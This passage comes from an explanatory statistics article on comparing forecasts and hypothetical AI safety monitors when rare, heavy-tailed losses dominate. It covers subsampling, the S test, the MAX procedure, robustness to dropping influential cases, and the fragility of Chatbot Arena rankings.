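At indices of 1.5 and below, a hundred times as much data hardly improves the Diebold–Mariano test, because larger losses are always possible than the record is long enough to contain. In the monitor example, by contrast, the largest possible loss is fixed, so a long enough record eventually shows how often it happens.

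Whether the tails are symmetric or skewed matters for safety measures. Two monitors with the same kinds of weakness might fail badly about equally often, but a comparison between a cautious monitor and a cheap one with a blind spot is likely to be skewed.

### Subsampling

Subsampling estimates the thresholds from the record itself, so the analyst does not have to assume a normal distribution or know the tail index. Frederiksen and colleagues use the following procedure for a 5% false-positive rate:

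1. Compute T for the whole record of n periods.
2. Choose a block length b. They use 1.5 × √n, rounded down, which is 47 for a record of 1,000 periods.
3. Compute T again for every stretch of b consecutive periods. A record of 1,000 periods has 954 such stretches, which overlap.
4. Find the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these results.
5. Report a difference if T for the whole record lies outside that range.

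If the two methods are equally good, and both the blocks and the whole record are long, T has approximately the same distribution in each, so the thresholds reflect any skewness. If one method is better, T grows with the length of the record, so the whole record eventually gives a more extreme value than the blocks do. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate approaches 5% and the power approaches 100% as the record grows, provided the index is above 1 and the blocks get longer but make up a shrinking fraction of the record. In their simulations with finite variance, the power was similar to that of the Diebold–Mariano test.

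These guarantees are of little use for a short record. When two methods are equally good and the index is 1.1, subsampling still detects a difference between them in 50% of 1,000-period records. The simulations of equally good methods include no shorter records, so they provide no evidence about a record of 40 or 60 periods. The block length also matters. Yamashita proposes using the estimated index and skewness to help choose it, but estimates of both are poor when the record is short.

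Subsampling cannot detect a loss that has not happened. In a perfect 60-month record for monitor B, the block length is 11 and T is √11, or 3.3, in every block, so both thresholds are 3.3. T for the whole record is √60, or 7.7, which is above both thresholds, so the result favors B, as it does with the Diebold–Mariano test.

### Comparing forecasts of financial risk

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. For each day, ten methods forecast the level that the return had a 5% chance of falling below. Three methods used only the returns from the last 125, 250 or 500 days. Four were GARCH models, which estimate today's volatility from recent volatility and returns, and the other three were newer "score-driven" models. The researchers fitted the models to data from the 1990s and compared the forecasts over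 6,333 days from January 2000 to December 2025.

The loss was the gap between the return and the forecast, multiplied by 0.95 if the return fell below the forecast and by 0.05 otherwise. This "tick loss" suits forecasts of the level that returns should fall below only 5% of the time.

By the Diebold–Mariano test, one of the GARCH models was significantly better than each of the nine other methods. Under subsampling, it was still significantly better than the three score-driven models, but not than any of the three simple ones. Against the 500-day method, for example, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 3.8, far above the critical value of 1.96, but T was 5.2, within the subsampling range of −2.1 to 6.3. The estimated tail index of the loss differentials was about 1.5, and 86% of the most extreme differentials came from days when the 500-day method did badly.

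Frederiksen and colleagues suggest that the tests disagree because of heavy, skewed tails. However, their theory predicts that such tails mostly produce false positives in favour of the method with the rare large losses, which here is the 500-day method, and the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the GARCH model. The subsampling range may have been widened by the lack of a correction in T for correlation over time. It may also have been widened because the procedure does not subtract the overall average from the blocks, so a real lead for the GARCH model would raise T within them. Frederiksen and colleagues also describe a version that does subtract the average, which would be a useful check. The application shows that the choice of test can change the conclusion, but it does not settle which conclusion is right.

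Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated shorter records and more extreme risks. With up to two years of daily data and forecasts at the 1% or 2.5% level, the Diebold–Mariano test had little power against models that underestimated the risk. It also sometimes found a significant difference in favour of the worse model.

The tick loss shows why. Suppose two models forecast the level that returns will fall below on only 1% of days. The cautious model puts it at −5% and the other at −3%. When the return is above both levels, as on almost every day, the cautious model's loss is higher by 0.01 × 2, or 0.02. When the return is below both, the other model's loss is higher by 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, which is 99 times as much. The monitor example has the same proportions. Only a tiny fraction of days favour the cautious model, and a short record may contain too few of them.

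Bauer concludes that such comparisons need several years of daily data, but warns that the process generating the returns may change in that time. A safety team would face a worse version of this problem, because it would have fewer observations and AI models change faster.

### When the mean is not finite

If the tail index is below 1, the average never settles. At an index of 0.75, a record eight times as long typically has an average about twice as large, because new events keep exceeding the largest so far. Frederiksen and colleagues explain how such an index could arise. Stock returns have an index of about 3, so volatility measured from squared returns should have an index of about 1.5, and the squared error of a volatility forecast should have an index of about 0.75.

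Equal predictive ability then cannot hold, because the average loss differential does not exist. Yet the usual tests rarely reject it. T does not grow with the length of the record, and subsampling rejects equal predictive ability only about 5% of the time even in very long records. In simulations with an index of 0.5, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected it in only 1% of 10,000-period records.

Frederiksen and colleagues therefore propose multiplying T by the average absolute loss differential, which keeps growing if the mean is not finite. With thresholds from subsampling, this modified test gave a positive result in 20% of 2,000-period records and 36% of 10,000-period records at the same index. A positive result means that the average differential either differs from zero or does not exist. It does not show which method is better, and in these simulations neither was, because extremes were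 equally common in both directions.

No real incident can cause infinite damage, so a true mean loss always exists. But if the worst possible incident is far larger than any on record, the average of the recorded losses will behave as if damage had no limit. A safety team can then compare monitors on a more stable measure, such as the median loss, the average loss after capping each incident at a fixed amount, or how often each monitor lets through an incident above a given severity. None of these measures shows which monitor prevents more damage in total.

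### Before and after the rare event

One huge shock makes the Diebold–Mariano test miss real differences, while heavy tails can make it detect differences that do not exist. Both problems arise because the estimated standard error depends on whether the record includes a large event. In the monitor example, the true standard error is 1.28. The estimate is 0 until B misses something, which understates the uncertainty, and rises to 1.67 after a single miss, which overstates it.

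A small change to the example shows both problems. Suppose B still saves one unit in 99% of months, but large events now hurt A as often as B, so the differential is 99 or −99, each with probability 0.005. B is now truly better, by an average of 0.99 units a month. Again, about 55% of 60-month records contain no large event, and the test correctly favors B. If one large event occurs, t is 1.6 when it hurts A and −0.4 when it hurts B, so the test does not detect B's advantage in either case.

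The test therefore finds a difference in about 55% of records whether B is better or the monitors are equally good. Its power is no higher than its false-positive rate, so a significant result does not help distinguish the two situations.

A perfect record does put an upper limit on how often large losses occur. With 95% confidence, 60 months without one rule out a rate above about 5% a month, but in the original example, a rate of 1% is enough to cancel B's entire advantage.

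## Tests that look for a short episode

The Diebold–Mariano test summarises a whole record with one average, so it cannot distinguish a steady advantage from one extreme month. Two other tests check whether one part of the record differs from the rest. The S test suits an episode whose date the analyst knows beforehand, and the MAX procedure one whose date is unknown. Iacone and colleagues apply both to loss differentials from economic forecasts, so applying them to the incident predictors A and B is a new use.

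### The S test for an episode at a known date

The econometrician Donald Andrews introduced the S test in 2003. It describes the loss differential in period s as

d_s = μ + θ × I_s + u_s

Here μ is the average differential in ordinary periods, I_s is 1 in the suspected period and 0 in all others, and u_s is noise. The hypothesis is that θ is zero, meaning the suspected period is no different from the rest. An ordinary regression test would not work, because it relies on averaging many observations to make the estimate of θ approximately normally distributed, and only one observation carries information about θ. Andrews instead uses the other periods to find out how large deviations usually are.

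For a 5% false-positive rate in a record of T periods, the steps are:

1. Subtract the average of all T differentials from the differential in the suspected period and square the result. This is S.
2. For each of the other T − 1 periods, subtract the average of the remaining T − 2 ordinary periods and square the result.
3. Find the value that 95% of the results from step 2 do not exceed.
4. Report that the suspected period differs if S is larger than that value.

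In the 40-period record where 39 differentials have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 and the last is 101, the overall average is 3.5, so S is 97.5², or about 9,500. If the other differentials are roughly normal, about 95% of their squared deviations are below 4. The test therefore detects the episode easily, although the Diebold–Mariano statistic for this record is only 1.4. A larger shock raises S but not the threshold, because step 2 excludes the suspected period.

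Iacone and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the record gets longer. The proof requires the differentials to have a finite variance and the same distribution in every ordinary period. The Diebold–Mariano test has a less strict requirement, since it allows noise to be larger in some years than in others. The S test can wrongly flag an ordinary month in a noisy year as an episode.

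In the eight-month record of predictors A and B, S for month five is about 6,950, and the largest of the seven comparison values is 10. But if all eight months had the same distribution, any given month would have the largest S about one time in eight, so the false-positive rate is about 12.5%. No threshold based on seven months can lower that rate to 5% and still let the test detect anything.

Picking month five because it has the largest differential also biases the S test. Every record has a largest differential, so an analyst who finds it and then tests it will nearly always report an episode, even when there wasn't one. The date has to come from something other than the losses, such as the start of a pandemic or the day a company gave its AI agents internet access.

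### Episodes of several periods

An episode may last m periods instead of one. The analyst then combines the m deviations u₁, …, u_m into

S = (w₁u₁ + … + w_mu_m)² / (w₁ + … + w_m)

and compares the result with the same quantity for every stretch of m consecutive ordinary periods. In the simplest version, all the weights are 1, so S is the squared sum of the deviations divided by m.

Andrews proposed weights that account for correlation between neighbouring periods. Each weight is a row sum of the inverse of the covariance matrix, an m-by-m table of how deviations in neighbouring periods vary together. Taking the inverse gives less weight to periods that seem to vary a lot. Andrews estimated the matrix from the whole record, which works if the episode is moderate. An extreme episode makes its own periods look highly variable, so the test gives them very little weight.

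Including the episode when estimating the matrix can make the test miss a large shock. Suppose the ordinary deviations are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and a two-period episode has deviations of 2 and 50. The analyst estimates the matrix by averaging over 80 two-period stretches, including the episode. If we ignore the episode's small effect on the mean, the weights are about 0.96 for the first period and −0.01 for the second, so the period with the shock gets almost no weight. S is 2.7, below its threshold of about 3.7. With a matrix estimated only from the ordinary periods, both weights are 1 and S is 1,352, far above a threshold of about 3.8. Iacone and colleagues recommend estimating the matrix without the episode, although they found that equal weights also worked well in their simulations.

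### The MAX procedure for an unknown date

The MAX procedure comes from a stock market study, *Real-time detection of regimes of predictability in the US equity premium* (2021). Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues wanted to detect short periods in which some variable predicts share returns, while those periods were still going on. They measured predictability in many short windows and compared the largest value in recent windows with the largest in an earlier period. Iacone and colleagues simplify this by using the squared loss differential of each period.

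The analyst divides the record into a reference period, which should contain no episode, and a later monitored period. The analyst reports an episode if the largest squared differential in the monitored period exceeds every squared differential in the reference period.

The false-positive rate follows from a counting argument. Suppose that there are R reference periods and N monitored periods, that nothing has changed between them, and that the differentials are independent with no ties. The largest of the R + N squared differentials is then equally likely to fall in any period. The chance that it falls in the monitored part is

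false-positive rate = N / (R + N)

The formula gives 1/20, or 5%, for one monitored period after 19 reference periods, and 2/10, or 20%, for two monitored periods after eight reference periods. For long records, it also holds when differentials are correlated over time, as long as their distribution stays the same and the dependence between periods fades as they get farther apart.

An analyst can lower the rate only by monitoring for less time or finding a longer reference period. A 5% rate requires a reference period at least 19 times as long as the monitored one. For predictors A and B, monitoring only month five, with months one to four as the reference period, gives a rate of 20%. Month five far exceeds the reference maximum, but the procedure ignores the size of the difference.

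The false-positive rate covers the whole monitored period, so a team can check every month without further correction. Repeating an ordinary significance test each month would produce more and more false positives. But the MAX procedure also becomes unreliable if monitoring goes on too long. With 19 reference months, the false-positive rate reaches 50% after another 19 months. In an example by Harvey and colleagues with 400 reference months and 30-month windows, the rate is about 40% if monitoring continues until month 680 and 20% if it stops around month 520.

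An undetected episode in the reference period makes later episodes harder to detect, because it raises the value that later months have to exceed. Harvey and colleagues suggest checking the reference period first and, if necessary, using only its more recent part or leaving a gap before monitoring starts. They offer a second procedure for episodes that are long but not extreme. It sets a lower threshold and reports an episode if the longest unbroken run of values above that threshold is longer in the monitored period than in the reference period. This procedure detects an episode only after a delay, because the run has to build up first.

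The counting argument does not require a finite variance, so heavy tails do not raise the false-positive rate of the MAX procedure, but they do make its positive results easy to overrate. If the tail index is 3, only 0.1% of new records are at least ten times the old record. At an index of 1.1, about 8% are. A monitor's worst month can therefore be far worse than any earlier month even though the underlying process has not changed.

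### Simulations with 80 periods

Iacone and colleagues compared the tests on simulated records of 80 periods, running each setting 10,000 times. The noise was normally distributed with a variance of 1.8. They gave one method a constant advantage, an extra advantage in the last one or three periods, or both. The table shows how often each test reported a difference when the noise was uncorrelated over time. The Diebold–Mariano test used a bandwidth of 8, and the MAX procedure monitored the last four periods.

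| Constant advantage | Extra advantage in the episode | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation, 10% window | Fluctuation, 30% window | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | None | 98% | 55% | 89% | 4% | 5% |
| None | 5.2 in one period | 4% | 1% | 2% | 96% | 88% |
| None | 52 in one period | 0% | 7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 52 in three periods | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 52 in one period | 12% | 54% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
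| 0.65 | 52 in three periods | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that the S test and the MAX procedure cannot detect a constant advantage. Such an advantage is the same inside and outside the suspected period, so they report it no more often than their false-positive rate. The Diebold–Mariano test almost always detects it, but fails once the record also contains a large episode, as the theorem on a single large shock predicts. In a 40-period record with the same constant advantage and a one-period episode of 52, the test detected no advantage in any of the 10,000 runs.

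The S test does slightly better than the MAX procedure because it uses the date. When the extra advantage in one period was only 2.08, about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, the S test detected the episode in 31.5% of runs and the MAX procedure in 18.5%.

Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, the fluctuation test can detect a large episode that fills enough of a short window. With a window of eight periods, it detected a three-period episode in 79% of runs when the extra advantage was 13 in each period of the episode, and in all runs when it was 52. It did not reliably detect a one-period episode, and a larger shock made detection less likely (7% at 52 and 1% at 104). The 54% in the fifth row is partly a coincidence, because the constant advantage adds just enough to the window containing the shock to lift the statistic from slightly below its threshold to slightly above it.

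When half of each period's noise carried over into the next, the false-positive rate was 7% for the Diebold–Mariano test, 5% to 7% for the S test, and 6% for the MAX procedure. It was 7% for the fluctuation test with the short window and 14.5% with the long one. Other simulations are less favourable to short windows. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, used windows of 3 to 14 periods in records of 50 to 400 periods. In their simplest setting, the fluctuation test found a non-existent difference in 7% to 17% of records.

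Demetrescu and colleagues therefore propose new thresholds for short windows, based on extreme value theory. These lowered the false-positive rate to between 2% and 10% in the same setting. Their rule of thumb gives a window of five periods for a record of 80. With that window, if one differential is huge and the rest are zero, the statistic is about √(80/5), or 4.0, which is only slightly above the new threshold of about 3.9. The test would therefore detect the episode, which the fluctuation test misses with its eight-period window.

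The simulations by Iacone and colleagues use normally distributed noise, which rarely produces extreme values. With heavy-tailed noise, ordinary periods would include large differentials, which would raise the thresholds of the S test and the MAX procedure and make a real episode harder to detect. The 100% power in the table is for shocks about 39 times the standard deviation of the noise.

### US economic growth in 2020

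Iacone and colleagues based their simulated episode, which lasts three of 52 periods, on forecasts of US gross domestic product (GDP) before adjustment for inflation. They compared the median answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast that GDP would stay at its last known level. The naive forecast leaves out both real growth and inflation, so it is almost always too low. They deliberately chose a poor benchmark because any reasonable test should show that the professionals did better.

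The record has 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, and the first three quarters of 2020 can be added. Negative test statistics favour the professionals, and the fluctuation statistics are the most negative in each record.

| | 2000–2019 | With three quarters of 2020 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, professionals | 0.61 | 0.77 | |
| Root mean squared error, naive forecast | 1.29 | 1.94 | |
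| Ratio of the two errors | 0.47 | 0.40 | |
| Diebold–Mariano | −5.76 | −1.75 | ±2.26 (±2.25 with 2020) |
| Fluctuation, 10% window | −4.80 | −3.72 | ±3.39 |
| Fluctuation, 30% window | −5.41 | −2.38 | ±3.01 |

The professionals' relative accuracy improved in 2020, but the Diebold–Mariano test, which had given overwhelming evidence in their favour, no longer found a significant difference once 2020 was included. The errors in the table imply that their lead in squared error averaged 1.3 per quarter before 2020 and about 53 in 2020, so three of the 83 quarters supplied about 60% of their total lead. The fluctuation test with the short window still detected a difference, as it did in the simulations with three-period episodes.

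The S test could use the date of the pandemic, one of the largest economic shocks on record, which did not depend on the forecasts. With equal weights, S was 7,576, against a threshold of 10.9. With weights from a covariance matrix estimated on the quarters before 2020, S was 3,060, against a threshold of 3.6. With Andrews's original weights, which use the whole record, S was 0.21, against a threshold of 1.92, so this version did not detect the shock.

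This failure was hard to foresee from the simulations, where all three versions detected every three-period shock of 5.2 or more. That is probably because each simulated shock was the same size in all three periods. The real shock was uneven, with a single quarter accounting for about 60% of the 2020 total. When a shock is uneven, the original weights can fall mostly on a period when little happened, as in the two-period example.

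The MAX procedure used the 80 earlier quarters as its reference period and had a false-positive rate of 3/83, or 3.6%. The largest differential in 2020 was 96.8 in absolute value, compared with 6.0 in the 20 years before, so the procedure flagged an episode.

### Should an evaluation leave crises out?

Iacone and colleagues would exclude a short period of extreme instability and run the usual tests on what remains. This gives a sensible answer for US GDP, because the statistic of −5.76 reflects a lead that the professionals held for 20 years.

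One objection is that people need forecasts most in a crisis. Iacone and colleagues acknowledge that such periods carry the greatest risk of catastrophic errors and often matter more than others. Demetrescu and colleagues found that the professional forecasters typically beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions and were about level with them in calmer times. An evaluation that left out recessions would therefore miss most of the survey's advantage over those methods.

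The harm done by excluding an episode depends on whether the two parts of the record agree. They agree in the US study, where the professionals were ahead both before and during 2020. *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy* (Siliverstovs, 2021) describes a case where they disagree. It compares two sets of forecasts of euro-area growth for 59 quarters from 2006 to 2020. One set came from a factor model, which combines five monthly indicators such as industrial production and exports, and the other used the average of past growth rates. The table shows their mean squared errors.

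| | Expansions (45 quarters) | Recessions before 2020 (11 quarters) | All recessions (14 quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 0.066 | 2.146 | 24.482 |
| Factor model | 0.088 | 0.577 | 9.030 |

The factor model's mean squared error was 62% lower over the whole record but 33% higher in expansions. Leaving out only 2020 would not have revealed this, because the earlier recessions were enough to put the factor model 61% ahead. Siliverstovs recommends plotting the running total of the differences between the two methods' losses. The total moves steadily if one method is consistently better and jumps if a few periods account for most of the difference. In his data, it jumped in two quarters of the 2008–2009 recession and two quarters of 2020.

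He proposes reporting expansions and recessions separately. This answers the objection to excluding data, because all the data are kept, and it avoids a pooled average that describes neither state. Siliverstovs, in *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, goes further and calls the factor model's superiority illusory. His figures do not support that for a user who cares about squared error. Compared with the past average, the factor model was worse by a total of about 1 unit over 45 quarters of expansion and better by a total of about 216 units over 14 quarters of recession.

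Separate figures let each user combine them according to how often they expect a crisis:

average differential = (1 − p) × ordinary differential + p × crisis differential

where p is the share of periods in crisis. Even with the milder recessions before 2020, the factor model has the lower average loss if p is above 1.4%, or about one quarter in 72. The same formula could help a safety team choose between a monitor that is cheaper to run in ordinary months and one that catches more in severe incidents. The difficulty is estimating p. One severe event in 60 months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monthly rate anywhere from 0.04% to 8.9%, and the choice of monitor may change within that range.

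Separate reporting can also introduce a statistical bias, because a recession is an outcome and sorting forecasts by outcome biases their scores, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* shows. Scores for the crisis period can favour a forecaster who always exaggerates, like the "extremist" that Lerch and colleagues simulated. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) identifies two recent comparisons of weather models that still scored forecasts only when an extreme event occurred.

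Publishing scores for both the largest outcomes and the rest lets readers see when a forecaster exaggerates. In that simulation, the extremist had the lower mean squared error on the largest 5% of outcomes, but the overall figures imply that its error on the other 95% was about 7.2, against 0.6 for the informed forecaster. Someone who compared them only on the largest 5% would choose the wrong forecaster.

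It is safer to sort cases by something known before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by the forecast itself avoids the bias. For example, an evaluator could take all the months for which a predictor forecast more than ten incidents and check what happened in them. For forecasts that give a full probability distribution, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that put more weight on extreme outcomes but still reward honest forecasts. They see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts. A safety team could also sort by operating conditions, such as internet access, which can be recorded before the outcome is known.

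### From one episode to the next

A positive result from the S test means that the differential during the episode was unusual compared with other periods, not necessarily that the two methods differed during the episode. If monitor B normally leads by 10 with little variation and the monitors tie during a crisis, the S test can be positive because the usual lead is missing. Both tests square the differentials, so the analyst has to look at the original values to see which method performed better.

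Something other than the suspected event may cause a positive result. Harvey and colleagues point out that their tests respond to any change relative to the reference period. If a developer replaced its AI model shortly before an incident, the new model may have shifted the loss differentials, and the tests cannot distinguish its effect from the incident's.

Even a clear win in a real episode is weak evidence about the next one. If two monitors are equally good in severe incidents and never tie, each has a 50% chance of winning any given incident. One of them would therefore win a single incident, whatever the margin. Data from thousands of ordinary months doesn't help, because those months contain no severe incidents.

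*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for forecast intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome nearly always. Comparing them depends on the number of misses, or outcomes outside the range. When a record is so short that it probably contains no misses, every valid test has almost no power.

If the only evidence is which of two monitors did better in each severe incident, keeping the false-positive rate to 5% requires at least six incidents, and with only six, the same monitor must do better in all of them. If the monitors were equally good, one or the other would do better in all six about 3% of the time, compared with 6% for five out of five. The six incidents would also need separate causes.

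## Checking a result by removing the few cases that matter most

The S test requires a known date, and the MAX procedure requires a reference period without episodes. An analyst who has neither can remove a few cases, repeat the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the smallest share of the data whose removal flips a result's sign, changes its statistical significance, or produces a significant result in the opposite direction. The "most influential set" is their term for the small group of cases whose removal changes a result the most. Their examples come from economics, where a government may copy a policy because it worked in a trial elsewhere. If a handful of households determined the trial's result, the policy may fail in a slightly different population.

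### Removing cases from an average

For an average loss differential, the most influential set is easy to find. Removing m of n cases changes the average d̄ by

change = −(sum of d_i − d̄ over the removed cases) / (n − m)

where d_i is the differential of case i. If the average is positive, removing the largest differentials lowers it most. To find the smallest set that flips the sign, an analyst sorts the differentials and removes them from the top until the rest add up to less than zero.

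In the eight-month record of predictors A and B, removing month five is enough to flip the sign of the result. The 40-period record with a steady lead and a last differential of 101 is much more robust. After removing the last period, the analyst would have to remove about 24 of the other 39 to flip the sign, if the differentials in those 39 are roughly normally distributed.

The t-statistic also puts a minimum on how many cases must be removed to flip the sign of an average. If removing one case is enough, t (with the ordinary variance) is at most 1. In a record of more than ten periods, flipping the sign of a significant average requires removing at least four. However, removing just one can make a significant result lose its significance.

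### Influence scores

Most results are more complicated than an average, and trying every possible removal takes too long. There are about a billion ways to leave out four cases from 400. If each analysis takes one second, running them all takes 33 years.

Broderick and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They give every case a weight, which is 1 if the case is in the data and 0 if it is not. A case's influence score is the rate at which the result changes when its weight moves slightly away from 1. The procedure has three steps:

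1. Run the analysis once on all the data and calculate every case's influence score.
2. Sort the scores and add them up, starting with the most extreme, until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
3. Remove those cases and run the analysis again.

If the conclusion changes in step 3, the result depends on those cases, even if the approximation was rough. A conclusion that doesn't change might still be reversed by removing some other small set of cases.

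For an average, the influence score is (d_i − d̄)/n. It ranks the cases correctly but understates the effect of removing m of them, because it divides by n instead of n − m. The difference hardly matters when removing ten cases from 10,000, but it does in a short record. Month five has a score of 10.4, which predicts an average of 1.2 without it, but the actual average without it is negative. The approximation is unnecessary for short records, because a computer can try every small subset. A 60-month record has only about 36,000 subsets of one to three months.

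In regressions, the scores can also select the wrong cases. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point a million units away along both axes. The extra point pulled the fitted slope to almost 1. The fitted line then passed so close to this point that its influence score was nearly zero, and the method removed an ordinary point instead.

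In another simulation, ten distant points changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing any one of them has little effect because the other nine keep the line close to where it was, a problem known as masking. Choosing which points to remove by adding up their individual effects selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive after their removal. A stepwise method, which removes the most influential case, refits the line and repeats, found all ten. It passed every test Huang and colleagues ran on realistic data, although it can fail on artificial data.

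Broderick and colleagues report another failure, in a model of how much the effect of small loans varies between countries. They dropped the 0.5% of households whose removal should have reduced the estimated variation most, but the estimate rose. It was already close to zero, its lowest possible value, where a straight-line approximation works badly.

### Why a large sample may not help

A few cases can decide a result even when none of them is unusual. Suppose two monitors review the same 10,000 transcripts of misbehaviour. Monitor A misses 300 that B catches, B misses 240 that A catches, and they agree on the rest. If every miss counts as 1, B's lead is statistically significant (t = 2.6). Removing 16 of the cases that only A missed makes the difference non-significant, and removing 61 of them, or 0.6% of the data, puts A ahead.

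Broderick and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. According to the influence scores, removing a share α of the data can reverse a conclusion if

signal / noise ≤ shape

The signal is how far the result must move to reverse the conclusion. If the conclusion is the sign of an average, the signal is that average and the noise is the standard deviation of the observations. The shape depends on α and the distribution of the influence scores. For α = 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the scores are normally distributed, and it can never exceed 0.1.

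A test of statistical significance compares the same ratio with 1.96/√n, which shrinks as the sample grows, while the shape does not. With a million normally distributed observations and an average of 0.023 standard deviations, the t-statistic is 23, but removing the most influential 1% of observations still flips the sign of the average. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't make the typical difference between two methods larger relative to the variation between cases.

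### Three economic studies

The table shows some of the results that Broderick and colleagues re-analysed. The Oregon study used a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and surveyed about 23,700 people a year later. The second study examined how Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, affected consumption in their villages. The third measured how access to small loans affected business profits among 16,561 Mexican households.

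| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Removals that change its significance | Removals that flip its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: health not poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 100 (0.43%) | 155 (0.66%) |
| Medicaid: days of unimpaired activity | 1.32 (0.56) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Progresa: other households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |
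| Small loans: profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 14 (0.08%) | 1 (0.01%) |

The first Medicaid result is 5.5 standard errors from zero, but removing fewer than 1% of the respondents can reverse its sign. The Progresa result for poor households is much more robust. The result for their better-off neighbours is fragile, even though the original analysis had already excluded households with extremely high consumption, so trimming outliers doesn't guarantee a robust result.

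The loan study resembles a record with one huge loss differential. Removing a single household changed the loans' estimated effect on profits from −4.5 to 0.4 and nearly halved the standard error, from 5.9 to 3.2. Removing 15 households produced a significant positive estimate of 7.0, with a standard error of 2.5. The original estimate was not significant, so it did not show that the loans reduced profits. Treating it as good evidence of no effect would also have meant relying on very few households.

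### Rankings of language models

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI leaderboards. Its main dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two language models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. The dataset held 57,477 votes from when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, so the results do not describe today's leaderboard.

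Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If models i and j have scores θ_i and θ_j, then

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The scores are the ones that make the observed votes most likely, and a tie counts as one win and one loss. Huang and colleagues calculated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models' scores. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then recalculated all the scores to check whether the order had changed.

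Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked far below it. Such a defeat is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so it lowers the loser's score more than a defeat by a closely ranked model would. One vote was on a question about packaging Python code, and the other was on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times.

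This fragility arises partly because the leading models are so close. After Huang and colleagues deleted all votes involving the second-placed model, it took the removal of 38 more votes to change the leader. After they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which is only 0.1% of the data. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals share a place. Changing the group in first place took 29 removals, so allowing for sampling error reduced the fragility but didn't eliminate it.

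The top ranking on MT-bench, an older test with 80 carefully designed questions, was much harder to change. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 as the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench separated the models more clearly because it used expert judges and difficult questions, often on reasoning and mathematics. The expert judges are probably not the whole explanation, because changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%, when a language model was the judge. MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top two came from different developers, so the gap between them may have been larger.

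The method can miss influential sets of votes, so removing fewer than 92 might be enough to change the MT-bench result. The Chatbot Arena finding is certain because the recalculated scores confirm it.

The same check could show whether a ranking of red-team methods depends on a few prompts. That would be a new use, because these leaderboards measure which answers people prefer, not safety.

### The objection to choosing cases afterwards

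One objection to this check is that the analyst looks at the data and then picks the cases whose removal would change the result most. No real sampling process works like that, and any lead disappears if someone removes enough of the evidence for it. Rankings are more stable when the removed cases are chosen at random. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The leader never changed in the other leaderboards and sports records they examined, including MT-bench.

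They reply that random removal shows how much the ranking depends on which votes happened to be in the sample, while worst-case removal shows whether very few votes decide it. This matters if those few votes are mistakes or reflect circumstances that won't recur.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) addresses the objection by testing whether the most influential set has more influence than chance would produce. Konrad and Kuschnig divide the rest of the data into blocks and find the largest influence in each. They then fit a distribution for such maxima, which accounts for the analyst having searched for the worst case, and calculate how often chance would produce an influence as large as the one observed.

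One example is a finding that rugged terrain, which usually hinders economic development, helps it in Africa. A single country, the Seychelles, influenced this result far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). In a dataset on law students, removing 77 of 20,800 cases flipped the sign of an estimate, but this was within the range expected from chance. A change of sign alone is therefore not evidence that anything is wrong with the data.

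The test covers only linear regression, and a record of 40 or 60 months would provide few blocks. It is also narrower than a safety team might want, because if losses have a heavy tail, it is normal for one month to outweigh all the others. The test may then find no excessive influence, even though that month determines which monitor looks better.

A more serious objection for safety work, which also applies to excluding crises, is that the rare cases may be the ones that matter. Broderick and colleagues compare a farming trial with a trial of small loans. If one plant produced a whole harvest's worth of corn, the farmer would still have the corn. But if one borrower became rich while all the others became destitute, the average profit might rise, but the programme could be a failure. A monitor's benefit is more like the corn, since preventing one catastrophe can be worth more than preventing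 hundreds of minor incidents.

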